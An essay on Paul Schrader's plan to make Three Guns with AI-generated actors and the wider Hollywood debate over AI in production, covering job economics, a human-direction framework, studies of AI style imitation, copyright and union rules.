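In the original script the brothers were Black, and Schrader worried early on about how that would look. He wanted Antoine Fuqua, the Black director of *Training Day*, to direct. Fuqua became the film's producer, sold the script to Netflix and seemed to think Schrader should direct. Schrader feared accusations of "cultural appropriation" and suggested co-directing with a Black director, according to World of Reel (2023).

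The project stalled. In early September 2026, Schrader announced at the Venice film festival, where he was with a different film, *The Basics of Philosophy*, that he would revive *Three Guns* with "AI-generated human prototypes" in place of well-known actors. The Playlist's *‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026) reports the plan and his response to fears about employment, which was "Those jobs are gone, babe." He said people could scream "Stop AI" all they wanted, but they couldn't stop it. The A.V. Club attributed this to his lifelong Calvinist determinism. His reply is weak, since something inevitable can still be bad, and critics had already stopped *Punky Duck*.

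Schrader then told The Playlist why he had turned to AI (*Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI*, 2026). He said he had sent the script out and that Black actors did not want to be in a film with "no good Black people". The project "sort of died", he said. "But then AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors." He also said he could understand why people were upset about AI.

Many critics didn't believe him. Matt Schimkowitz, in AV Club's *Paul Schrader just going to let AI do his racist movie*, wrote that plenty of actors would be eager to appear in a crime drama by the writer of *Taxi Driver*. Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* expressed similar doubts. Donaldson (2026), in *Paul Schrader's AI Love Takes a Very Gross Turn*, suspected either a very bad script or an excuse for getting rid of actors. Her reaction may be the most worrying for Schrader, because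 she owns a framed poster of his *Cat People*, used to make a point of seeing all his films, and said that people like her would not be the audience for this one.

Boots Riley called the claim that Black actors wouldn't play criminals "a f*cking lie" (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Paul Schrader Says AI Means He ‘Didn’t Need Black Actors’*, *Complex*). Riley had just released *I Love Boosters*, a film about three Black women who steal luxury goods. Schrader answered that "fun-loving shoplifters" were hardly comparable to a corrupt cop, a drug lord and a sexual predator.

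That is a reasonable distinction, but Denzel Washington won an Academy Award for playing a corrupt detective in Fuqua's own *Training Day*, so a villainous part alone doesn't put off leading Black actors. Schrader's original claim was narrower, that they objected to a film in which *every* Black character was bad. His claim is hard to check because the reports name none of the actors who turned the film down.

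Schrader soon changed his explanation. Giacomazzo reports that he told *MovieMaker* he could have found Black performers, but not three "BANKABLE" ones, meaning actors famous enough to secure the financing. He said he then rewrote the brothers as white men and still couldn't find three. He wrote that AI actors "need not be bankable."

If the white version failed too, the portrayal of Black people can't have been the only obstacle, and it may not have been the main one. A director who can't get stars can also make a cheaper film with unknown actors instead of using AI. Schrader also said he was making an AI film less for the story than because he was "fascinated by the technological possibilities". This is his most believable explanation, because it fits everything he had said about AI since January 2025 and doesn't depend on anyone having refused a part.

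Fuqua's reasons are also unclear. Black Information Network's *Director Turns To AI After Black Actors Refuse Film* (2026) says only that he removed himself from the project. Donaldson writes that Fuqua left when Schrader decided to use AI, but AV Club says Schrader reconfigured the film after Fuqua had gone. None of them quotes Fuqua, so he can't safely be counted among the protesters.

The A.V. Club lists *Three Guns* as the last of three planned films, after *Non Compis Mentis*, which will apparently have human actors, and *The Doors of Perception*, which is to include 15 minutes of AI-generated drug visions. According to Giacomazzo, Schrader said he had three projects without AI, the first due to start production in October. On 21 November, LiFO's *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026) reported that he was still preparing an AI film and quoted him in Greek as saying that he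 was opening a monster's cage.

The row had not made Schrader an outcast. In *Paul Schrader to Receive Ojai Film Festival’s Inaugural Storyteller Award*, Lindsay (2026) announced the honour in October, along with a fiftieth-anniversary screening of *Taxi Driver*. One festival prize is limited evidence of his standing, and it doesn't show whether bankable actors will want to work with him.

### The power to refuse a part

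Schrader's account of what happened to *Three Guns*, whether or not it was accurate, gave his critics a new argument. Donaldson objected that when Black actors apparently rejected the script, Schrader decided to "erase their autonomy in favour of AI". Film Stories' *“AI came along, and I didn’t need Black actors” says Paul Schrader* raised concerns about filmmakers using AI to tell stories about marginalised groups that those groups would not themselves want to promote.

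The reasoning is that a live-action film needs people to appear in it, and any of them can say no. If enough of them do, the filmmaker has to persuade them, change the script or give up. In practice this is an unintended safeguard, because a film about three Black criminals won't reach the screen unless some Black actors think it is worth making. The need for other people seems to have affected Schrader in 2023, when he was talking about a Black co-director. A synthetic performer can be made to play any part, so a director who uses one doesn't need to ask what actors think of it.

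Better technology won't resolve this objection, because a human actor's refusal matters less as synthetic performers become more convincing. Parsons or Bunch, by contrast, might soften their criticism if AI films turned out to be full of careful, deliberate detail.

The critics were not quite consistent about whether Black actors had refused such parts. Riley thought they had not, while Donaldson and Film Stories condemned Schrader for getting round their refusal. If Riley is right, there may have been no refusal to get round. But the objection doesn't depend on this one film, because any director with good enough software could do what Schrader described.

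A defender of Schrader could reply that novelists and animators have never faced such a check. A novelist can invent three murderous brothers without asking anyone to play them, and an animator can draw them. Few people think a novel needs the consent of the group it portrays, so it is not obvious why a film should. Schrader doesn't seem to have made this reply, though it follows naturally from his comparison between the AI filmmaker and the novelist.

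It works better for novelists than for animators. Most animated features need voice actors, who can turn down a part, and a large crew, some of whom can leave. Gutierrez ended *Punky Duck* by leaving. A novelist does work alone, but readers know the story is one person's invention. A realistic film of three Black men looks as if three Black men agreed to appear in it, and viewers may assume the actors thought the story was fair. A clear label could correct that impression, but it wouldn't restore actors' bargaining power.

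Still, actors' power to stop a film by refusing a part was never very fair. If Schrader's second explanation is true, only a handful of stars whose names investors trusted could have stopped *Three Guns*. When an unknown actor refuses a part, the director usually casts another unknown. Stars also turn down good scripts, sometimes because of money or scheduling, and a director might be glad to make an unpopular but honest film without them. Synthetic performers would therefore allow some worthwhile films to be made along with the ugly ones. Investors and distributors could still refuse to back such a film, but unlike actors, they would not have to perform it.

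## The case for AI under human direction

Most speakers at AI on the Lot took a position between Schrader's and his critics'. They wanted AI in almost every part of production but still meant to hire actors. The main advocate of this view was Albert Cheng, who heads AI Studios, a division that Amazon MGM Studios opened in autumn 2025. Cheng thinks AI is good at mimicry but can't make decisions, so it takes a person to produce anything of quality.

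Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* quotes a promise Cheng made in March 2026: "We'll always use human writers, actors, directors, heads of departments, among others." His reason was that American copyright protects only what people create, so Amazon needs people involved throughout if it wants to own its shows. That is a stronger reason than goodwill, but it makes the promise depend on what copyright law requires.

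After calling Cheng "just afraid" in the keynote, Schrader added, "I think it is going to happen," according to Geo News. His prediction only partly answered Cheng, who was saying what Amazon would do. Amazon could keep its promise and another company could still release the first hit with a synthetic lead.

### Project Nara and the Creators' Fund

Cheng's division has built a production tool called Project Nara, which only Amazon MGM and the filmmakers it selects can use. An artist asks for a shot, and Nara passes the task to whichever AI model suits it best. Some of the models come from outside companies, and Amazon trained others on films and shows it already owns. The team can edit and comment on the result in the same workspace, or work on it in programs animators already use, such as Maya and Blender. According to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*,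 this mixture of models solves problems that no single model can, such as keeping a character's face the same from shot to shot.

Nara also records where material came from and what people contributed to it. These records show that a person was in charge, and Cheng told the conference that they also help Amazon copyright the work and make money from it, creativetechorbit reports.

The GenAI Creators' Fund pays people to try all this. It supports professional filmmakers, gives grants to online creators with large audiences, and offers start-ups access to Amazon's expertise. In the first trial, teams had eight weeks to make an animated short with a test version of Nara. Amazon then ordered three children's series. *Cupcake & Friends*, from BuzzFeed Studios, is about a sleepover, and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, from the former Nickelodeon executive Albie Hecht, is about a young K-pop band that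 goes into space. Jorge Gutierrez abandoned the third, *Punky Duck*, two days after Amazon ordered it.

Gutierrez was used to spending two years on a pilot, but *Punky Duck* got its order in two months. "It's like you have sex and then someone hands you the baby," he said in AFP's *Amazon greenlights AI-generated shows for children*. Some of that speed may have come from Amazon rather than the software. Amazon was keen to have AI shows to announce, while at the older studios where Gutierrez had spent years developing projects, much of the time goes on waiting for executives to approve them.

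### Would cheaper shows mean more jobs?

Cheng told Samantha Masunaga of the *Los Angeles Times* that AI could cut the cost of a show to half, or almost to a fifth. He wants to make more shows for the same money. He accepted that crews might be smaller, but argued that people would move from job to job faster, "so your job totals are actually going to be bigger".

A hypothetical example shows when that would be true. Suppose a studio has $200 million and makes five conventional series at $40 million each. Each series employs 200 people for 40 weeks at an average of $2,500 a week. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows keep the budget and wages fixed but change the rest. A "week of work" is one person employed for one week.

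| Cost per show | Shows | Crew per show | Weeks per job | Jobs | Weeks of work | Crew's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | 5 | 200 | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| $20m | 10 | 120 | 40 | 1,200 | 48,000 | 60% |
| $20m | 10 | 120 | 20 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 30% |
| $8m | 25 | 100 | 20 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 63% |
| $8m | 25 | 100 | 10 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 31% |

The number of jobs goes up in every case, as Cheng said it would, but the amount of work doesn't. The last row has two and a half times as many jobs, but if the same thousand people share them, each person works 25 weeks instead of 40. Cheng's point about turnover is correct for the number of jobs, but it is little comfort to people who have to pay rent every month.

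With the total budget fixed, total work rises only if the work on each show falls by a smaller percentage than the show's cost. A show made at half the cost, for example, must still provide more than half the weeks of work it used to. If wages are also fixed, a larger share of the money has to go to the crew. AI would therefore have to save mainly on other things, and the AI itself costs money.

That is possible for a biblical epic. Jon Erwin's series about Moses, starring Ben Kingsley, was shot entirely in a studio, which must have saved a good deal on travel and sets. It is much harder for animation, the format of all three of Amazon's first orders, because animation has no location shoots and spends most of its money on people.

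The producer Ryan Kavanaugh told the conference that AI had reduced a budget from $150 million to $70 million. Of that $70 million, $40 million was "below the line", meaning crew and physical production. He doesn't seem to have said how much of the original $150 million would have gone to the crew, an important figure that producers usually leave out in public.

According to Hoodline (2026), Erwin says his methods are three to five times faster and cost less than 30 per cent of the usual amount. As a rough estimate, if the cost is exactly 30 per cent, total spending and crew sizes stay the same, and jobs get shorter in proportion to the speed, the total amount of work would be between a third less and about a tenth more than before. If crews also shrink, most of that range is a loss. Erwin also says *Moses* employs 600 people in Los Angeles, but his team prepared it in three weeks and shot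 it in one, so some of those jobs may have been very short.

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the co-founder of DreamWorks, gave a much gloomier estimate. Context's *Hollywood animation, VFX unions fight AI job cut threat* quotes him as saying that a top animated film used to take 500 artists five years and would soon take less than a tenth of that. If such a film also cost a fifth as much, a studio could make five for the price of one, but the five together would provide less than half the work that one film used to.

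Even the fixed budget is a generous assumption, because Amazon might keep some of the savings and viewers won't have five times as much time to watch the extra shows.

Los Angeles could still gain even if the industry as a whole lost. Cheng wants tax incentives for smaller, AI-assisted productions and argues that a show made on a soundstage needn't go to London. Duke University reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, so work that moved back would be welcome, but London would lose that work.

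Total job numbers also don't show who gets the work. The Animation Guild expects entry-level positions to be the most vulnerable, so a studio could employ as many people as before but have far fewer places for beginners. People can also agree with Cheng about human judgement and still worry. In a pilot study described in *The Limits of Disruption*, conducted before the more advanced video tools came out, visual effects artists were adamant that AI couldn't replace their judgement, yet they feared for their finances.

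### Contracts, logs and storyboards

Others who accept AI as a tool attach conditions to its use. Lori McCreary, who runs the production company Revelations Entertainment, thinks it is no longer useful to ask writers whether they used AI, because so much ordinary software now includes it. Kay (2026), in *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference*, reports that she advises putting in contracts whether people used AI and how. Nik Kleverov, who is directing the partly AI-made family film *Critterz*, said his company logs every prompt to show that it didn't refer to anyone else's titles. Such a log is good evidence of what the filmmakers asked for, but it can't show whose work the model learned from.

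IATSE, the union that represents many film crews, accepts AI as a tool for its members provided that none of them lose their jobs. McCreary and Kleverov could meet their own conditions by keeping good paperwork, but whether the union's condition is met depends on the result of the calculations above.

Martin Scorsese's use of AI looks like the mildest of all, because he used it for storyboards, which audiences never see. In his statement for Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, he says he has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and has always struggled to show other people what is in his head. He tried the company's software on one scene and found it "creatively freeing". The images would go to his production designer, art designer and cinematographer "for them to build on".

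The Art Directors Guild, whose members include illustrators and set designers, was furious. In a statement in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, it said that helping directors visualise their films is its members' job, and that the software had probably learned to do it from their work without consent or payment. It called the idea that AI could match its members "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema".

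Scorsese could fairly reply that the drawings he is replacing are partly his own. But in the company's promotional video, he described making "a film in your private room" and then passing it on to a crew of 50 or 100. An illustrator who works with a director also contributes ideas, and might suggest a better staircase. If the crew receives finished pictures, that conversation may never happen. Scorsese also came to the company through a business connection, an investment firm co-founded by his manager, according to TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*.

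Nobody could say that Scorsese's storyboards lack human direction. The guild's complaint is that they have only one human directing them.

### The Kennedy framework

The most detailed attempt to define human direction is "Human Generative Workflows", which The Ankler's *First Look* published in August 2026. It proposes a shared vocabulary for AI in finished footage. The document came from a group organised by Kathleen Kennedy, the former head of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute. The group had met privately since November 2023.

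The document classifies AI by how people use it. "Utility techniques" are jobs that generally have a correct answer, such as cleaning up noise or erasing a wire. In a "human generative workflow", artists use generative models but control the result in detail, correcting it as they go. "Machine generative" material comes from prompts alone and replaces human work, such as an actor's performance. The group thinks that work in the first two categories can generally be copyrighted and that machine generative material probably can't.

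The main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated short that about 45 people made with support from Google DeepMind. The artists painted the film's look by hand and trained small models on those paintings. Animators then supplied rough animation, which the models turned into finished images. Where an image was wrong, the artists painted over it and trained the model again. Software generated every frame, but it is hard to argue that nobody directed the work.

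The film's director, Connie He, told TheWrap that using AI probably made it more expensive than ordinary animation. This complicates Cheng's case, which depends on both human control and low costs. Painting over bad frames takes time, and a show made at a fifth of the price has little budget for it. The tools may get cheaper, and a research project is bound to cost more than routine production. Still, the easiest way to save money is to accept the software's output. Cheng seems to see the danger. He told the conference that AI is "addictive" and that people shouldn't "let our brains go to waste".

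The document is also vague about how much control is enough. A director who types a prompt, rejects forty results and adjusts the forty-first falls somewhere between pressing a button and doing what He's team did. The US Copyright Office judges such cases one at a time, so producers and unions would have to agree on their own threshold before putting these categories in a contract.

### Objections from both sides

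Schrader objects that this limit won't last once someone makes money by breaking it. A studio that insists on human leads would then be paying for actors its rivals do without. Copyright may not prevent this either. According to the Copyright Office guidance quoted in the Kennedy document, a larger human-authored work keeps its copyright even if it includes AI-generated elements. A film with a human writer, director and editor might therefore stay protected even with a synthetic lead. The lead's generated face might not be protected, which would undermine Schrader's idea of a star whom the studio owns, but the studio could still sell the film.

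Schrader's "pixelator" is also a problem for the framework. A director who shaped a synthetic face expression by expression would have exactly the detailed control the framework asks for. The document's rule that human generative workflows are not for replacing actors does not follow from its definition of control. That definition protects directors and animators fairly well, but actors need a separate promise, and Amazon can withdraw Cheng's whenever it wants.

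Critics object that people like Cheng have already conceded too much. The Kennedy document deliberately leaves out training data, consent and what happens to displaced workers, which are most of what the Art Directors Guild was angry about. Training a model on your own paintings still leaves the question of training data open if you start with a model that has already learned from other material, as He's team did.

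Loryn Brantz makes this complaint about a character she created while working at BuzzFeed, the Good Advice Cupcake. She says she pleaded with BuzzFeed's chief executive not to make *Cupcake & Friends*, the AI series based on the character. In Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*, she calls the result "a soulless AI puppet". BuzzFeed replied that people would do the writing, storytelling and animation, that it would have loved to involve her, and that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP that it owns".

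BuzzFeed could also have made a hand-drawn series without Brantz, so part of her grievance is an old dispute over who owns a character. But her case is hard for Cheng to answer, because nothing went wrong by his standard. People will make the creative decisions on *Cupcake & Friends*, though BuzzFeed and Amazon will choose those people.

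## Whether ChatGPT can write a convincing Schrader script

Albert Cheng and the Kennedy group both assume that AI needs a person in charge to produce good work. Schrader expects that it soon won't need one, at least for films like his. He may be right about some parts of the job and wrong about others, because an idea, a scene and a whole screenplay differ in how hard they are to imitate.

### How a language model imitates a writer

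In training, a language model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next piece, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve the next prediction. After trillions of these corrections, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text. It doesn't consult stored screenplays when it writes, although models can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in training.

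Schrader's name occurs in that text alongside journals, guilt and Robert Bresson. Critics have described his films, he has explained his formula to interviewers, and people have posted copies of *Taxi Driver* online. A model trained on all this can roughly predict what follows the words "a Paul Schrader film". It has also learned about debt collection and webcams from text unrelated to Schrader, and it can combine those subjects with his formula.

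A prompt changes the model's predictions without changing the model. The prompt "An idea for a film" could produce almost any story. Adding Schrader's name makes a story about a lonely man with a secret much more likely, and one about a talking dog much less likely. The model then writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece affects the next, so once it has written "debt collector", the rest has to suit a debt collector. A user can improve the imitation by pasting in pages of Schrader's work. A web search does something similar automatically by finding relevant pages and adding text from them to the prompt.

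A developer can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of text, such as one writer's books. That does change the model's internal numbers.

Schrader was probably wrong that ChatGPT had just read all his scripts, since someone would have had to supply them and his request was one line long. But the speed he gave, a "matter of a minute", is not absurd. Twenty-five screenplays of 20,000 words each come to half a million words, and some current models can take in about that much in one prompt.

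Schrader may have supplied some of the treatment's material himself without thinking about it. He had given ChatGPT an old script in January 2025, and ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, in his case months of them, if that feature is switched on.

### An idea is the easy part

"The Collection Agency" is evidence only of one author's opinion of one answer, which he knew ChatGPT had written. He also judged it at the stage where imitation is easiest.

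*The Reader is the Metric* describes an experiment comparing film synopses by people and software. Researchers collected 30 human synopses from sources such as Wikipedia and generated 30 more, each about 80 words long, with a fine-tuned version of BART-large, a small language model from 2019. Across more than 24,000 ratings, readers scored the AI synopses higher on most qualities, though the human ones kept a slight lead in creativity. People write Wikipedia plot summaries to inform readers, so the human writers were not trying very hard to make them appealing. Even so, if a model that modest can produce an appealing synopsis, an appealing idea from ChatGPT is little evidence of how good the resulting script would be.

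Schrader knew he was reading AI, and the same experiment suggests that this could have swayed his judgment either way. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that ratings fell when readers learned that software had written a synopsis, but that human synopses falsely labeled as AI were rated higher than before. Schrader may have marked the treatment down because a machine wrote it, or been generous because he hadn't expected a machine to do so well.

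### The parked BMW

The later AI session that Schrader walked away from produced at least one screenplay scene. LiFO describes the scene much as Singh does, adding that the light is moonlight and the house has two storeys. Both articles appeared within days of the *Guardian* interview that Singh quotes, and both probably rely on it. Their agreement is fair evidence of what Schrader said, but he is the only source for how good the scene was.

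Singh thinks the quality Schrader recognised was economy. A stage direction has to give the director, the cinematographer and the production designer enough detail to picture the same thing, and an extra adjective can make that harder.

But many good screenwriters are economical. Film schools teach students to write short, visual stage directions, and a model trained on many screenplays would learn the habit from other writers' work. The BMW example may show that the AI could write like a professional, which is impressive, but not that it could write like Schrader in particular. He ought to be the best judge of the difference, but he had asked for a Paul Schrader film and was listening for his own voice.

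Singh also points out that Schrader can explain in painful detail where the cab in *Taxi Driver* came from. On screen, though, the audience sees only how he uses the cab, over nearly two hours, to show a man who meets people all night and stays completely alone. One scene can't show whether the BMW would ever mean anything. Schrader had a plan for 40 more scenes and could have asked for any of them. A later one, such as the twenty-third, would be interesting to see.

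### When readers don't know who wrote it

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested imitation much more carefully, though with prose rather than screenplays. The study compared 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 distinguished authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Writers and models received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

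Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, when shown the author's original passage, the one closer in style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates.

For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each version to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They excluded the original passages used in the test from the training.

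The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The first row follows from Chakrabarty and colleagues' odds ratios, and the second gives their own estimates.

| | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Schrader's keynote experiment belongs in the first row, with an expert reader and a much less detailed prompt than any in the study. His verdict of "second-rate" roughly matches the experts' choices. The second row supports his forecast. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that had marked the text as AI-written, and an AI detector that had caught 97% of the prompted excerpts caught only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned excerpts shared little wording with the authors' originals, so the model wasn't just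 copying them.

The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of raw text was also low, at $81 per author before any human editing. At that price, someone could have done the same with Schrader's writing in 2025 for less than half of what he says an extra costs for a day. Authors with more published work were no easier to imitate, so Schrader's large output would not necessarily have helped.

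The human competitors were imitators too, so readers chose between a graduate student's imitation of Han Kang and a computer's. If AI wins that contest, it is the better mimic, but the comparison doesn't test whether it writes as well as Han Kang. "First-rate Schrader" presumably means writing as good as Schrader's own, which would require that second test.

The researchers also told the writers and the models what each passage should contain, so their study tested only voice. Schrader's keynote experiment mostly tested an idea, and voice only a little. Neither tested how well anyone could manage a viewer's sympathy over a whole film, which is what Schrader does best.

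All three models date from 2024, several generations before those available at the end of 2026. The experts' dislike of prompted writing is the result most likely to be out of date, since newer models may avoid the old clichés without fine-tuning. A *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite is some evidence of this. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI.

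### Tests on scripts

*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with scripts for short dramas, which are serials with very brief episodes. Five readers compared human scripts with two AI versions from the same system. One version used a library of writing skills built up in training, and the other was written with the library empty. The human scripts beat both, winning 47 comparisons against the better AI version, losing 21 and tying 7.

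The one professional screenwriter on the panel preferred the AI script in 9 of 15 pairs, while the other four readers preferred it in only 12 of 60. When readers chose the human script, they most often mentioned the dialogue. Five readers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and two of them co-wrote the paper. The complaint about dialogue still matters, because neither of Schrader's published samples seems to have contained any dialogue.

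Short dramas are also an unlikely place to find a script like Paul Schrader's. Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, says they are known for "formulaic stories with a cliffhanger every 2 minutes". Myers, a screenwriting blogger, was responding to news that 600 writers and five short-drama studios had tried an AI writing tool called Screenburn. He was unimpressed by the number of writers, since the two branches of the Writers Guild have 21,000 members. The studios' interest didn't surprise him, and it probably wouldn't surprise Schrader. Splice Today's *AI Will Own Hollywood* (2025) quotes Schrader as saying that he could write an episode of *CSI* by watching a dozen others to learn the template. He thought AI would do it better because it is faster and cheaper and "does not waste its time with any pretension".

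Whether a script convinces also depends on who reads it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) proposes a way of judging very short stories in Spanish and reports that literary experts and keen readers evaluate them quite differently. Producers, agents and actors read a screenplay years before the public sees the film, so it has to convince experts first. General readers like AI prose more than experts do, but that would help a finished film more than an unsold script.

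### The same film ten times

If a hundred writers ask the same model for an idea, each may get a good one, but the ideas may be rather alike because the model tends to produce likely ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliance on generative AI made creative writing less varied as a whole. A single user can't easily notice this. In January 2025 Schrader asked ChatGPT for one idea in the style of each of thirteen directors, a request that encourages variety. He would have learned more about how alike its ideas are by asking a hundred times for the same director.

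Ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film would be poor imitations if they had nothing in common, because his own films resemble one another. According to Balmer (2026), in *Schrader returns to guilt and redemption in Venice premiere*, Schrader keeps returning to a solitary hero but changes his job, and the latest is a professor of philosophy.

But a short prompt is likely to produce the best-known kind of Schrader film, and he has made other kinds. *Mishima* tells a novelist's life story partly through stylised scenes from his books. *Oh, Paul Schrader*, in A Rabbit's Foot, calls *Oh, Canada* (2024) a departure from the solitary men of the films before it. Even with the professor, Schrader wanted to get away from the journal. He told The Ringer (2024) that the man is writing a book about the philosopher Spinoza, which supplies the narration.

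That is a small change, but it is the sort a model trained on his earlier films is least likely to suggest, because everything it has learned about him points to the journal. If a user asked for something different, the model might well suggest a book, but it would be the user who had noticed that the journal had become a habit. So an AI could become very good at writing like the Schrader of 2017 while he went on to do something else.

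### "There first has to be a Paul Schrader"

In January 2025, Christian Becker, a producer on *The Drew Barrymore Show* and one of Schrader's Facebook followers, conceded to him that AI could produce "somewhat compelling versions" of famous directors' work, but said new voices would not emerge "because AI won't even know them". Movieguide's *This Director Advocates for AI in Hollywood* prints his comment in full.

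Becker is right that the imitation depends on an original, and Schrader agreed in the keynote. Schrader took this to mean that AI still needs artists, while Becker feared there would be fewer of them.

Schrader partly accepted the obvious reply that human writers borrow too. He borrowed from *Pickpocket* for more than *Taxi Driver*. He ended both *American Gigolo* and *Light Sleeper* (1992) much as Bresson ended *Pickpocket*, with a man in prison and a woman who loves him. He also learned from Bresson's narration. In *Pickpocket*, he told The Ringer, we see the thief write that he went into a bank, hear him read it, and then see him go in. Schrader thinks Bresson was playing with the audience's sense of time, and he admired the technique enough to build his career partly on men reading from journals.

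Kenneth Anger's *Scorpio Rising* (1963), which Splice Today uses as an example of work without precedent that AI couldn't make, combines motorcycle footage, occult imagery and pop songs. These all existed already, and Anger's contribution was to see that they belonged together. If so, combining existing things doesn't prevent AI from being original. It would need to find a combination nobody had thought of and recognise that it was good. A model could easily produce thousands of such combinations, but recognising the good one is harder, and Schrader did that when he picked one idea out of ten.

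This reply doesn't resolve Becker's worry about beginners. Schrader borrowed a great deal from *Pickpocket*, but he learned to write while doing it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a finished mixture of Bresson and New York also borrows, but doesn't practice writing.

Becker was probably wrong that AI won't know new voices. The writers Chakrabarty and colleagues chose for imitation included young, emerging ones, and how much a writer had written made almost no difference to the results. An AI company could imitate a newcomer soon after a first or second book appeared. This is worse for the newcomer than being unknown to AI, because the imitations could appear before the newcomer has built a reputation.

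### What the law and the Writers Guild say

American copyright law protects a writer's words and scenes but not style. Schrader couldn't successfully sue over "The Collection Agency" merely because it features a lonely man with a guilty secret, any more than Bresson could have sued him. He would need to find his own expression in it, such as a copied speech or a closely copied sequence of scenes.

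The stronger legal argument concerns training, because developers copy whole works to train their models. Courts have to decide whether this is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, partly by considering its effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of AI books could harm authors' sales even if none of those books copied a sentence. He thought famous writers would suffer least, and worried that the next Agatha Christie would go unnoticed.

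Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is at Columbia Law School, think he worried too little about famous authors. For authors whose books sell because of their distinctive voices, readers in the study often preferred the imitations. The researchers argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's works to imitate that author should not count as fair use, and that a general model has a better claim to fair use. They also suggest that developers could block such imitations, or that courts could require a clear label. The readers judged blind, so the study can't show whether a label would change anyone's mind, though the synopsis ratings suggest that it might.

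Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission or buy, whereas most novelists keep the copyright in their books. So even if training on a Schrader screenplay infringed copyright, the legal claim would often belong to a studio.

The Writers Guild's basic rules on AI come from the contract that ended the 2023 strike. That contract ran until 1 May 2026, and the next agreement may have changed some details. Under the 2023 terms, AI can't count as a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary or source material. A studio can't require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them was AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The guild also kept its right to argue that training AI on members' scripts is illegal, but the studios did not accept that it is.

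These rules protect money and credit more than style. Suppose a studio generated "The Collection Agency" and hired someone to turn it into a screenplay. The studio couldn't treat ChatGPT as the first writer and pay the human less for a rewrite, which was one of the main fears in 2023. But the contract wouldn't stop the studio from asking for a Schrader imitation, and Schrader would have no claim to a fee. A studio might still be wary of a script straight from a prompt, because it probably couldn't copyright the result.

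### A fair test

A proper test would use Schrader scripts that no model could have seen. He has several because he has been planning new films, and these would suit the test better than scripts that producers turned down years ago, which may not be his best. Someone other than Schrader would reduce each script to a one-page premise. A current model would write a full screenplay from each premise, given only a prompt and some samples. A second model, fine-tuned on his earlier scripts, would write another, and an experienced screenwriter would write a third in his style. The screenwriters should have several months, as Schrader does. Nobody should edit the AI scripts or pick the best of fifty attempts, because then the test would partly measure the editor's judgment.

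Professional script readers, people who know Schrader's films well and ordinary filmgoers would then read the scripts in pairs, with the writers' names removed. They would say which script they thought Schrader wrote and, separately, which film they would rather see. They should also mark each script, because choosing between two scripts doesn't show whether either is good. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) provides a suitable scale. More than 20 experienced Chinese television writers used it to mark scenes out of 12, from "unacceptable" to "exceptional".

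About 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to tell an even contest from one that Schrader wins 60% of the time. They would have to cover many different scripts, since 200 opinions of one screenplay would mostly measure that screenplay. At two scripts per comparison and perhaps $100 per reading, the readers would cost around $40,000. The human screenwriters would cost much more, and Schrader would have to lend out unproduced work, which he might reasonably refuse.

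If readers chose the AI scripts about as often as Schrader's own and rated both highly, his term "first-rate" would be fair. If the AI scripts beat the human imitations but lost to Schrader's, they would still be second-rate Schrader, though better than what any imitator a studio could hire would write. Schrader could also run a simpler test at home by having a friend mix a few AI scenes with scenes by people who know his work, then seeing which ones frighten him.

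## Whether studios should stop paying extras

Schrader was joking when he asked why studios don't "just make" their extras, but a producer trying to save money could ask the same question seriously. The answer depends partly on what a crowd costs and partly on a new union contract, which SAG-AFTRA members were voting on at the time.

### Schrader's $180

The union minimum for an extra is $231 a day from 1 July 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). That was a 3% rise, so the minimum on the day of the speech was about $224, and Schrader's figure of $180 was about a fifth too low. An article by Mastercard gives $187, an older union rate, and Schrader may have had a similar figure in mind.

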